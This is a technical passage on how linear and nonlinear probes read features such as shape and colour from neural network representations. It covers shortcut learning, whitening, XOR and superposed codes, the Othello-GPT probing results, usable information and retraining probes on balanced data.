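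When the shape neuron is noisy, excluding yellow also raises the probe's training accuracy. Suppose the neuron has the wrong sign for one picture in ten, and the three training combinations are equally common. A probe that reads only the shape neuron is right 90% of the time. A probe that also rejects everything yellow gets all the yellow squares right, which raises its training accuracy to 93.3%, but its accuracy on yellow circles drops from 90% to zero. More training data of the same kind would only reinforce the rule, because every yellow picture in it would be a square.

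The linear probes in the 2023 experiment were in much the same position. They misread size and shape in most familiar images on dSprites and 3dshapes, and whatever a linear probe cannot read acts as noise for that probe. They could therefore gain accuracy from the exclusion, while the MLPs, which read familiar images almost perfectly, could gain very little. The control depends on nearly the opposite assumption.

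### Why a probe may use colour when it doesn't need to

A linear classifier can give weight to a spurious feature even when that feature can't improve its accuracy. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that two kinds of imbalance in the data can cause this. The tasks it studies are deliberately easy. The real feature predicts the label perfectly, the spurious feature takes only two values in training, and the two features occupy separate coordinates.

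A geometric skew can lead a maximum-margin classifier to use a spurious feature even when the real feature is enough to classify every training example. A maximum-margin classifier has the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Let W be the length of the shortest vector that does this using only the real feature. Let M be the corresponding length for the minority alone, the examples in which the spurious feature disagrees with the label. A small group usually contains fewer hard cases, so M is usually smaller than W. The classifier can then have a shorter weight vector if it uses the spurious feature for the majority and the real feature mainly for the minority.

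With r = M/W and a spurious feature of −1 or +1, the weight on the spurious feature lies between

1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the spurious feature changes the score by twice the weight, so a weight of 0.8 would take an example from a score of 1 to −0.6 and make the answer wrong. If r is 1, the upper limit is zero and the classifier does not rely on the spurious correlation. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weight vector needed to separate two groups of handwritten digits became longer as they added examples. They also added an artificial background feature to the digits and reversed its correlation with the label in the test. The maximum-margin classifier did worse when the correlation in training was stronger.

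The other imbalance, a statistical skew, comes from how often each combination occurs. Their example has four points, much like the two-neuron code, but all four combinations are present and the spurious feature agrees with the label in a proportion p of the examples. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature for any p below 1. Gradient descent reaches that solution extremely slowly. After training for time t, the spurious feature's influence relative to the real one is at most of the order of

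ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln t,

and a lower bound shrinks at the same rate. Because t appears only inside a logarithm, halving the influence takes roughly the square of the training time. The early steps absorb the correlation, and as the loss falls, the later corrections become smaller and smaller.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues started from a balanced set of images and duplicated the majority until it outnumbered the minority by ten to one. Duplication does not move the points, so it cannot create a geometric skew. The networks trained on the duplicated data were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature. A linear probe stopped after a fixed number of passes, such as the 75 that Mahon and colleagues used, has the same weakness.

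When the yellow circle is the missing combination, the spurious rule is "blue means circle, yellow means square". It is right for blue circles and yellow squares and wrong for blue squares, which form the minority. Unlike the four-point example, this design omits one minority combination, so the published bounds do not apply exactly, but the same factors influence the probe.

The proof by Kumar and colleagues that a maximum-margin probe can use an unrelated feature makes fewer assumptions. It starts with the best probe that uses only the real feature. Scaling that probe's weights by a fraction α leaves room for a spurious component with √(1 − α²) of the original length, without increasing the total length. With α = 0.99, the probe loses 1% of its old margin and gains a spurious component with 14% of the original length. As α approaches 1, the loss shrinks faster than the gain, so a small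 enough change always increases the margin for the nearest examples, provided the spurious feature agrees with the label on all of them. Examples further from the boundary can lose some margin without becoming the nearest.

The condition explains why the maximum-margin probe ignored colour in the two-neuron example. All three training pictures lie equally close to the boundary, and two of them, the blue circle and the blue square, have different labels. Colour cannot separate these two, so the condition fails. Kumar and colleagues also prove that when the real feature has a single coordinate, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

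A small irregularity is enough to satisfy it. If the blue square has a shape reading of −1.2 instead of −1, only the blue circle and the yellow square remain nearest to the boundary, and they differ in colour. The maximum-margin probe then gives colour a weight of −0.2 for every 3 it gives to shape. This is a shortcut in the sense of the proof, but a weak one, because the yellow circle still scores 2.7, compared with 3.3 for the blue circle. The probe would misclassify the yellow circle only if the blue square's shape reading fell below −3.

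Overlap between the factors is a more serious threat. Suppose that turning an object yellow also lowers the shape neuron by 1.5. The code is still additive, but the shape neuron is now −2.5 for the yellow square and −0.5 for the yellow circle. The blue circle and blue square are still the closest pair, so the maximum-margin probe still gives the colour neuron no weight, keeps its boundary at zero on the shape neuron, and misclassifies the yellow circle as a square. A probe that added half of the colour neuron to the shape neuron would classify all four pictures correctly, but nothing in the three training pictures favours it.

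*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* contains a general result about such cases. For two factors with two values each, its main proposition covers the design in which three of the four combinations are available. If linear probes trained by gradient descent recognise the missing combination whichever one it is, and give the same probabilities whichever three they were trained on, then the code must be additive and the colour and shape directions must be at right angles. The paper acknowledges that requiring identical probabilities is an idealisation. Still, a linear probe needs a rather special code to be reliable on new combinations, so its failure on an ordinary code is not surprising.

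### Whitening the representation first

Whitening the representation before training the probe can remove some of these problems. It centres the representation, removes the correlations between its coordinates and rescales it so that it varies equally in every direction. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain why this helps in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. A maximum-margin probe uses the shortest weight vector that separates the classes. Without whitening, a small weight has a large effect in directions where the representation varies a lot, so training favours those directions even when another would separate the classes more reliably.

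In the yellow-circle design, whitening works perfectly if the code is additive and noiseless and the three training combinations are equally common. Whitening then turns the three training points into the corners of an equilateral triangle. The maximum-margin boundary runs parallel to the side that joins the two squares, so both squares get the same score. By the identity, the yellow circle then gets the same score as the blue circle, and the probe classifies it correctly. The difference-of-means probe has a parallel boundary, so whitening corrects it too. Whitening therefore removes both failures described above, the one caused by the large colour neuron and the one caused by overlap.

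Noise limits the remedy. Holstege and colleagues analyse a synthetic task with a real feature, a spurious feature and many coordinates of pure noise. They prove that as the task grows, with more noise coordinates than examples, the whitened maximum-margin probe keeps some weight on the spurious feature. The size of that feature no longer matters, but the amount of noise does. Their formula puts its influence, relative to the real feature's, at

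ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the spurious attribute and the label in training, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each feature. At a correlation of 0.8, the influence is about 2% when σ is 0.1 and 59% when σ is 1.

Holstege and colleagues also simulated the task with 1,000 training examples, a spurious attribute that matched the label 90% of the time, and a test set in which it matched half the time. The whitened probe was almost perfect when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and it still did much better than an ordinary probe when there were more. Whitening also improved robustness on standard benchmarks for spurious correlations. It requires no labels for the spurious feature, so it is easy to add to a linear control. But it can magnify useless noise when there are too few data to estimate how the coordinates vary, so in practice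 they use a corrected estimate.

Whitening makes it less likely that a linear probe's failure is due to a shortcut, but it does not enable the probe to decode a property that it could not already decode.

### How a nonlinear probe can fail where a linear one succeeds

The control also assumes that an MLP can follow misleading rules that a linear probe cannot. This assumption has better support, although the rules don't have to look like explicit exclusions.

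Lippl and Stachenfeld study kernel models, which transform the input in a fixed and possibly nonlinear way and then train a linear readout on the result. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like this under some kinds of training. The theory assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on which factor values they share. With two factors, the model's score for a training combination is then

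f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + f₁₂(colour, shape).

The last term lets the model memorise any set of labels, but the model can build that term only for combinations in the training data. For a new combination, such as yellow circles, the term vanishes and the score is just f₁(colour) + f₂(shape). So even a nonlinear model of this kind scores yellow circles as a linear probe does, by adding what it has learned about yellow to what it has learned about circles.

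A nonlinear model can still go wrong because of how it fits the familiar combinations. Colour alone gives the right answer for two of the three training pictures, the blue circle and the yellow square. The model can rely on colour for those two and memorise the blue square as an exception. It then applies the colour rule to the yellow circle and gets the wrong answer. A linear probe on the two factors cannot memorise the exception, so it must learn something about shape.

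Lippl and Stachenfeld calculate the effect for exactly this design, which they call partial exposure. Let S be the share of the model's similarity that comes from each single factor, with the rest coming from the combination as a whole. A purely linear model has S = 0.5. If the training scores are −1 and +1, the yellow circle's score is

2S² / (1 − 2S²).

That is 1 for the linear model, 0.47 at S = 0.4 and 0.09 at S = 0.2. The answer remains correct, but the margin shrinks as S falls. They also consider training without any yellow objects, which gives a score of S/(1 − S), or 0.67 at S = 0.4. Training on yellow squares therefore leaves the model with a smaller margin on yellow circles than if it had never seen yellow.

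These formulas give colour and shape equal importance. If colour is more prominent, the same calculation can produce an outright error. Suppose two pictures have a similarity of 0.5 when they share only a colour, 0.1 when they share only a shape, 0 when they share neither and 1 when they share both. The model fits all three training pictures exactly but gives the yellow circle a score of −0.21. Removing the part of the similarity that belongs to the combination makes the model linear, and the yellow circle then gets a score of 1, even though colour is still five times as prominent as shape. The control was built to find this pattern, in which the linear model classifies the missing combination correctly and the nonlinear model does not.

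Real networks show a similar weakness. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks on combinations of handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on combinations of small photographs. In one task, the correct answer depended on one of two features, and a separate context cue determined which one. In the hardest version, the cue alone predicted two thirds of the training labels, the same proportion as colour does in the yellow-circle design. The networks did worse than chance on new combinations in that version, but better than chance when the cue was less predictive.

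The theory is only a rough guide to MLP probes, because a network that starts with small weights can change its internal features during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that such networks solved a task that no kernel model of this type can solve. They also tested readouts from 1,800 disentanglement models trained on dSprites. On average over many tasks, the sum of separate contributions described the readouts' behaviour well, but the error did not fall with rising S as the theory predicted it would. The encoders in the 2023 experiment were models of this general kind, so we should not expect the theory's exact numbers to apply to them.

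A test on models of molecules shows more directly that nonlinear predictors can recover information that linear ones cannot. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) wanted to know how much these models encode about a molecule's geometry, apart from its composition (the elements it contains and their proportions). He used linear regression to predict each representation from the composition and subtracted the prediction. He then tried to predict the average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone, from the remainder.

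Ridge regression, a linear method, had an R² of about −0.003, no better than always guessing the mean. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, reached R² values between 0.68 and 0.95 across six models. The subtraction had removed only the linear traces of composition, and the trees reconstructed the mass from the nonlinear traces that remained.

The contrast is large partly because of how the test was set up. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the proportions of the elements, and Steier had removed those proportions, among other quantities, so a linear method had almost nothing left to find. The trees recovered information that was still in the representation. The experiment shows that a nonlinear method can still recover a property when linear methods no longer can, but not that a nonlinear probe will rely on this information when shape is also available.

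In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested which features classifiers rely on. They generated data from two features, a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was usually less predictive and never more. They embedded both in an input of 100 numbers and made the shortcut easier to learn by scaling up its contribution. They then compared each trained network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier, and called the difference the shortcut bias.

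Networks with a hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units, the usual nonlinear functions, relied too much on the amplified shortcut. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was the less predictive feature. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Networks with the same layers but no nonlinear function were relatively unbiased. In a mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks, the bias also appeared in ReLU networks but not in linear ones, although the proof relies on several approximations.

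Both features in these experiments were linear in the input, so the linear networks could have used the shortcut as easily as the others. The networks differed in which feature they tended to use. A linear probe may therefore avoid a shortcut that an MLP takes, even when both could learn it, which is a better justification for the control than the one Mahon and colleagues gave.

The number of examples probably explains the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that linear probes favour directions with large variation. Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 training examples for 100 input numbers, and the features were too noisy for a linear classifier to separate the classes without error. In that situation, multiplying a feature by ten just leads ordinary logistic regression to divide its weight by ten. The preference that Holstege and colleagues describe appears when the classes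 can be separated without error, which happens easily when the representation has more coordinates than there are examples. Probes on the large hidden states of language models are often in that situation, so their linear controls may be less resistant to shortcuts than the parametric study suggests.

An "unbiased" probe can still use the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues measure bias against the best classifier for the training distribution, which uses the shortcut whenever doing so improves its predictions. In the yellow-circle data, if shape is at all hard to read, the best classifier calls everything yellow a square. A linear probe with no shortcut bias in this sense would do the same and misclassify every yellow circle.

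## How the form of the code limits the control

A linear probe's rule is linear in the coordinates of the representation, but whether it is also simple in terms of colour and shape depends on how the encoder stores those two factors. Encoders can store them in many ways, and some of the differences don't change what a linear probe can compute. If the coordinates are rotated, stretched or shifted, for example, new weights undo the change. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves that, among probe families with a limited number of free coefficients, only polynomials up to a fixed degree have this stability. Linear probes are the family of degree 1.

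Nonlinear changes of coordinates are a more serious problem for the control. They can prevent a linear probe from decoding a simple property, or allow it to decode a complicated shortcut.

### Shape stored as an exclusive-or

Suppose the encoder has no shape neuron, but one neuron is +1 for yellow and −1 for blue. A second neuron records the exclusive-or (XOR) of "yellow" and "circle", with −1 when exactly one is true and +1 otherwise. Together, the two neurons still fully encode shape, because their product is +1 for every circle and −1 for every square.

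| Picture | Colour neuron | XOR neuron | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Blue square | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Yellow square | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Yellow circle | +1 | +1 | +1 |

No linear probe can read shape from these two neurons. For any weights, the scores of the two circles have the same sum as the scores of the two squares, so the circles can't both be above zero while the squares are both below it. A linear probe could get three of the four pictures right, but ordinary training on balanced data doesn't reach even that accuracy, because the logistic loss is lowest when every weight is zero. More training data would not help. A degree-2 probe can separate the circles from the squares perfectly because it can multiply two coordinates.

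Leaving out the yellow circle hides the problem. A linear probe can easily separate the blue circle from the two squares, so its training accuracy is perfect. But the equality of the totals means that

score(yellow circle) = score(blue square) + score(yellow square) − score(blue circle),

and all three terms on the right pull the score below zero. Every linear probe that fits the training pictures must therefore misclassify the yellow circle. An MLP could compute the product, but the rule "blue and circle" fits its three training pictures just as well. Both probes could be perfect in training and wrong on the yellow circle, even though the representation contains shape in full. The linear probe's failure would then reveal nothing about which rule the MLP had learned. On a random split, by contrast, the linear probe would drop to chance and the MLP would succeed.

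### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

The best-known case of this kind is Othello-GPT, the board-game model, and it took about a year to resolve. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model to predict legal moves. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and received no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

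Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the range of error rates across the model's eight layers.

| Probe | Errors on trained model (%) | Errors on untrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4–23.1 | 26.7–28.9 |
| MLP | 1.7–11.3 | 25.4–26.4 |

The linear probe did even worse than its error rate suggests. About 53% of the squares were empty, and whether a square is occupied is easy to work out from the list of moves. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, so the linear probe had learned hardly anything about colour.

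Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly. They also had causal evidence that the representation was real. When they adjusted the model's activations until the MLP probe decoded a different board, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board.

Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, noticed neurons that responded on every other move. He trained linear probes only on positions with the same player to move, and they were nearly perfect there and worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once he reversed their outputs. The model was recording whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. "Black" is the XOR of "mine" and "white to move", which Nanda calls "a pathological example for linear probes". He suspected that the MLP probe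 had computed this XOR itself.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, confirmed this by probing for "mine", "yours" and "empty", which raised accuracy to 99%, as described earlier. They could also flip a disc by adding a single probe direction to the activations. The model's predictions then contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 using the earlier, more elaborate method and 2.72 with no edit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same accuracies, and its linear probe worked even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. By the time of *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear board probes had become a standard way to check explanations of single neurons.

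If an experimenter suspects that a linear probe failed because the label was unsuitable, they can split the data by another factor and train a separate linear probe on each part. In the XOR code above, a probe trained only on blue pictures classifies shape perfectly. So does a probe trained only on yellow pictures, but its weights have the opposite sign.

In 2026, BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, published a puzzle model built to contain the same pattern. The model is a small network that predicts eight yes-or-no properties of a text. At the second hidden layer, linear probes read seven of them with more than 97% accuracy, but the eighth, Country, with only 43%. An MLP read Country with 96% accuracy. The designers had combined Country with another property, Food, in an XOR. Reversing the sign of the relevant coordinate according to Food raised the linear probe's accuracy on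 Country to 93%.

Country was linearly readable one layer earlier, at 99%, and one layer later, at 96%. Changing a single coordinate at the second layer changed the network's answers, so the later layers were using the information. A linear probe at that layer alone would have suggested that the network had lost this information.

Splitting the data doesn't always help. One entrant in the puzzle trained a network to place positive examples around a circle and negative examples at its centre. Any linear score at the centre is the average of the scores around the circle, so no linear probe can separate the two groups, although distance from the centre does. The positions around the circle were unrelated to the other labels, so splitting the data by one of those labels would still leave a full circle in each part.

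### Superposition

An encoder can make a linear probe fail without multiplying any features together. In superposition, a network stores more features than its representation has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Newgas (2025) explains in *Compressed Computation* that this works because only a few features are active at once, so the network can tolerate the small errors from the overlap.

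Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, distinguish features that are linearly represented from features that are linearly accessible. The representation is

y = Wz,

where z lists the strengths of all the features and each column of W is one feature's direction. Every feature contributes linearly to y. But when W has more columns than rows, many different lists z produce the same y, and no fixed set of weighted sums can recover them all.

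Knowing that few features are active narrows the possibilities, but only a nonlinear method can use that knowledge. An example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues has a million features, with 100 active at a time. Nonlinear recovery needs about 920 coordinates, while linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

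An example with three features in two dimensions illustrates the effect on new combinations. Two features are active at a time, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and the probe must decide whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. The training data pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data pair feature 1 with feature 3.

When the three directions are 120 degrees apart, only one linear probe fits the training data perfectly. If zᵢ is the strength of feature i, the probe's score before subtracting the threshold of 0.5 is z₁ for the first training pair, −z₃ for the second, and z₁ − z₃ for the held-out pair. If feature 1 has strength 0.9 and feature 3 has strength 0.6, the held-out score is 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the probe wrongly outputs no. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe detects only a quarter of the held-out cases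 in which feature 1 is above 0.5.

The features are still fully recoverable because each pair occupies its own third of the plane. A decoder could identify the third and then apply the formula for it. An MLP can express this rule, but none of its labelled training examples come from the third that contains all the test examples. Both probes can therefore fail on a recoverable feature that has its own direction.

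Sparse coding avoids the difficulty by solving a separate problem for every input. Given y and W, it looks for the list h that minimises

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the error in rebuilding y, and the second penalizes the total strength of the active features. A linear probe then reads the label from h. The method requires W, but because it starts over for each input, the combination need not have appeared before.

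Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 features. With the true W, accuracy on held-out combinations was about 97% at every size. When the method learned W from the data, its accuracy reached 92% with up to 500 features, against 83% for a linear probe on the raw representation. With many more features, it learned W badly and was less accurate than the linear probe. Sparse autoencoders, which replace the separate calculation for each input with a trained encoder, had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

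The benefit in real language models is less clear. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.79% and an ordinary linear probe 95.62%. These tasks did not hold out any combinations, because no public benchmark does so for concepts in ordinary text. Superposition is also less likely to explain the 2023 results of Mahon and colleagues, because their pictures varied in only a few ways.

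### Information that a probe can use

These cases all depend on the difference between what a representation contains and what a particular kind of probe can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this difference into a quantity. They first choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information that X provides about Y is

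I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest it can achieve without X. If V contains every possible function, H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X) is Shannon's mutual information.

Their main example is encryption. A reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt an intercepted message, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text. A reader with realistic computing power can learn almost nothing from it. Decryption therefore greatly increases the usable information without adding any mutual information.

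In the two-neuron XOR code with all four pictures equally common, the representation has one bit of mutual information with shape. An MLP probe can use the whole bit, but a linear probe can't use any of it. If the next layer multiplied the two neurons, a linear probe on that layer could use the whole bit too. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information.

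Hewitt applies the idea to probing in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, arguing that a successful probe sets only a lower bound on what a network encodes, because someone may later find a way to extract more. The bound from a linear probe can be very loose, as the first Othello-GPT results show.

Usable information also depends on the data. If the yellow circle is left out and the other three pictures are equally common, the uncertainty about shape is 0.92 bits. Linear probes can use all 0.92 bits, because the XOR code for these three pictures is linearly separable, but they can use no information about shape once the yellow circle is added back. High usable information on the training data therefore does not guarantee that the probe's rule will work on a new combination of shape and color.

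### When the code makes a shortcut linear

If an encoder's computations can make shape easier for a linear probe to read, they can do the same for a shortcut. In the earlier example of stars and moons in opposite corners of a picture, the position shortcut was nonlinear because the code had one horizontal and one vertical coordinate. If the encoder also had a neuron for their product, a linear probe could learn the shortcut with a single weight.

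The exclusion of medium circles can become linear in the same way. It was out of reach when a single neuron encoded size as −1, 0 or 1. Now add a neuron for the square of the size, which is 0 for medium objects and 1 for small and large ones. The score

shape + size² − 1.5

is 0.5 for small and large circles, −0.5 for medium circles, and lower still for every square. A linear probe can now learn exactly the kind of rule that the control was supposed to rule out.

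A richer code can also change which rule a linear probe prefers among those it could already express. Take a code with a colour neuron c and a shape neuron s, each −1 or +1. The maximum-margin probe reads the shape neuron alone and classifies the yellow circle correctly. Now add a third neuron for colour × shape. The maximum-margin probe's score becomes

−c + 2s − cs − 1.

| Picture | c | s | cs | Score |
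|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | −1 | +1 | −1 | 3 |
| Blue square | −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Yellow square | +1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Yellow circle (held out) | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The shape neuron is unchanged and would still be enough on its own. But the maximum-margin probe uses the new boundary because it lies about 1.22 units from the nearest training picture, compared with 1 unit for a boundary based only on shape. The three training pictures form an equilateral triangle with the yellow circle directly above its centre, so the probe gives the circle the average of their scores, two of which are negative. Whitening, which corrected the errors in noiseless additive codes, makes no difference here because the triangle is already equilateral.

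The result in this example depends on the training method and the strength of the third neuron. If an experimenter trains a logistic probe by gradient descent from zero, with the same step size for the weights and the constant, the yellow circle's score stays at exactly zero throughout, so the probe never assigns it to either class. If the third neuron takes the values −g and +g, the yellow circle's maximum-margin score is proportional to 1 − 2g². This is negative only when g is above about 0.71, so a weak product neuron does little harm.

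### XORs in language models

Language models contain something similar to product neurons. In an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, the inputs were true and false statements about where cities are. Half contained "not", and half began with "Alice:" instead of "Bob:". Linear probes could tell whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice:" and "not", an XOR for which the model has no obvious use. The probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on every XOR in the experiment.

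If language models represented all XORs as strongly as the basic features, linear probes should generalise very badly. For example, a probe might be trained to predict feature a on data where another feature b is always false. If both features are coded as −1 or +1, their product, which encodes their XOR, is always −a in training. It therefore predicts the label as well as a does, and the probe gives the two directions equal and opposite weights. When b is true, the product is +a instead, so the two contributions cancel and the probe does no better than chance.

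This argument holds even if a and b are uncorrelated. Any feature that never varied in training could cause the failure, and an experimenter could hardly balance the data for every such feature.

Yet linear probes often generalise. In the same experiment, a probe for truth trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on those beginning with "Bob:", although transfer between plain and negated statements was worse. The most likely explanation is that the model represents most XORs more weakly than basic features. If the product has strength g relative to a, the probe's score is proportional to 1 + g² in training and 1 − g² after b changes, so its answer stays correct whenever g is below 1, but with a smaller margin.

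The data fit this explanation. When the experimenter ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, the two basic features appeared on the first and third directions, and their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards.

The number of dimensions in a model's representation also limits how many XORs it can make linear. Making the XOR of every subset of n features linearly readable takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120, which is enough for at most 24 features. The model may linearly represent many XORs of two features, but not the XORs of every subset of hundreds of features.

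Newgas offers a reason why XORs appear. He trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair among 100 on-off inputs, of which only three were on at a time. Each neuron gave every input either a high or a low weight, more or less at random. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fell into four groups, and a weighted sum of the groups approximated AND. Different weights on the same groups give XOR, so a network trained only to compute AND also makes XOR linearly readable.

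However, reading the XOR takes larger weights than reading a single input. With the simplified neuron values in Newgas's explanation, the shortest weight vector that reproduces a single input has length 6.7, while the shortest for the XOR has length 13.7. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights will therefore tend to favour the basic feature. This makes a linear control more reliable than the argument about XORs would lead one to expect, but only for combinations that the network would not benefit from representing strongly. If a model's task often requires recognising Michael Jordan, the model may well represent "Michael and Jordan" as strongly as either name.

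### Random features

A network can make nonlinear rules linear without any training. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) draws on a classical result about random features. If a network with random weights is wide enough, a linear probe on its output can approximate a very broad class of smooth functions of the input.

One demonstration passed two hidden factors through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through an untrained network. When the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both factors almost perfectly, although a linear function of the factors explained only about 20% of the variation in the network's output. In a network trained with a penalty on large weights, such a function explained 99% of the variation, but the linear probe was equally accurate.

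The same mathematics applies to the true factors and to a shortcut. If the rule "circle and not medium" is smooth enough for the random features to approximate, a linear probe can learn it. In a very wide representation of this kind, a linear probe works like the kernel models of Lippl and Stachenfeld. It can therefore memorise exceptions and rely on colour, as can the nonlinear models it was meant to check.

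Real encoders are not wide enough for random features to make all information linear. Kutluozen and colleagues used linear probes to predict the positions of people and animals in simple drawings from 768 coordinates of DINOv3, a pretrained vision model. The probes explained 88% of the variance in position for the pretrained model and 33% for a copy with random weights. Tuning the probes' penalty on large weights raised the figure for the random copy to 66%. Random features alone can make a good deal of information linear at this size, but far from all of it.

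An experimenter can test whether a suspected shortcut is linear in a given representation by training a linear probe on a random split to predict the shortcut's answer, such as "circle and not medium", instead of the shape. If the probe succeeds, the shortcut is linear and the control cannot rule it out. If the probe fails, the experimenter still needs evidence that a linear probe can read shape.

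## Retraining the probe on data without the correlation

The most direct way to find out whether a linear probe can read shape is to retrain it on balanced data. Unlike the linear control, which changes the probe but not the training data, retraining changes only the data and leaves the representation frozen. If the retrained probe recognises new pictures of yellow circles, shape is linearly readable from the representation for that combination too, and the earlier failure came from the training data.

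In the earlier code with one colour neuron and one shape neuron, the difference-of-means probe misclassified the yellow circle as a square. With yellow circles in the training data, the circles average (0, 1) and the squares (0, −1). Retraining therefore changes the weight on colour from −1.5 to zero and raises the yellow circle's score from −1.375 to 2. In the XOR code, however, the linear probe drops to chance on balanced data, so retraining distinguishes two cases that had looked identical.

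Success after retraining does not prove that the original probe used a shortcut. The maximum-margin probe that failed because the factors overlapped gave the colour neuron no weight, but retraining on balanced data would fix it too. To show that a probe relied on the spurious feature, the experimenter has to examine its errors.

### Varying how well texture predicts the digit

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, changed only the training data and also recorded the wrong answers. They assigned a texture to each of the ten digits and drew handwritten digits in these textures. In a proportion p of the training images, the texture was the digit's own, and in the rest it belonged to another digit. They then trained a logistic-regression probe to name the digit from a frozen representation. With ten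 digits, texture is useless as a clue when p is 0.1 and a perfect clue when p is 1. In bits, the information that texture T gives about digit Y is

I(Y;T) = log₂10 + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/9).

In one set of test images, texture matched the digit as often as in training, and in the other it always conflicted with the digit. The scores below are averages over ten representations: raw pixels, two untrained networks and seven pretrained ones.

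| p | Information from texture (bits) | Accuracy, same correlation as training | Accuracy, conflicting texture | Conflict answers that follow the texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.617 | 0.589 | 0.051 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.766 | 0.568 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.861 | 0.505 | 0.174 |
| 0.75 | 1.72 | 0.912 | 0.383 | 0.313 |
| 1.00 | 3.32 | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.975 |

When texture and digit were perfectly correlated in the training data, the probe correctly classified 98.7% of the images where the two matched but only 0.5% of those where they conflicted, far below the 10% expected from guessing. It predicted the texture's digit on 97.5% of the conflicting images. These probes are all linear, so the shortcut was linear.

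The representations are the same in every row, so they cannot explain the fall from 58.9% to 0.5%. They may help explain why accuracy reaches only 58.9% when texture gives no information. Park and colleagues found that a representation's score in this condition depended closely on how well a linear probe could read shape from it. A probe can therefore fail both because of the correlation in its training data and because shape is hard to read linearly from the representation. Retraining roughly shows how much each contributes.

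The last row, where p is 1, is more extreme than a missing combination because digit and texture fit the training labels equally well. In the yellow-circle design, by contrast, the blue squares contradict the colour rule. The rows for 0.5 and 0.75 are a better comparison, and there the correlation lowers the probe's accuracy on conflicting images by about 8 and 21 points.

The same pattern appeared when Park and colleagues laid artificial textures over CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Accuracy on conflicting images fell from 56.9% to 11.4% as the training correlation went from absent to perfect. Removing the texture from the test images raised the 11.4% to 35.6%, which suggests that the probe had learned something about the objects but the texture overrode it. Two probes on the same vision transformer scored 89.4% and 89.1% on images with their training correlation,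 but 72.5% and 3.7% on conflicting ones, so accuracy on familiar data did not reveal the problem.

### An encoder that never saw the combination

The encoders in the texture study were fixed before anyone chose the textures. Mahon and colleagues, by contrast, withheld the test combination from both the encoder and the probe, and never retrained the probe alone. Del Rio, Hurtado and colleagues (2023) did retrain the probe alone, on a different task, in *Studying Generalization on Memory-Based Methods in Continual Learning*. They mainly studied continual learning, in which a network learns from successive batches of data and replays stored examples to avoid forgetting earlier batches.

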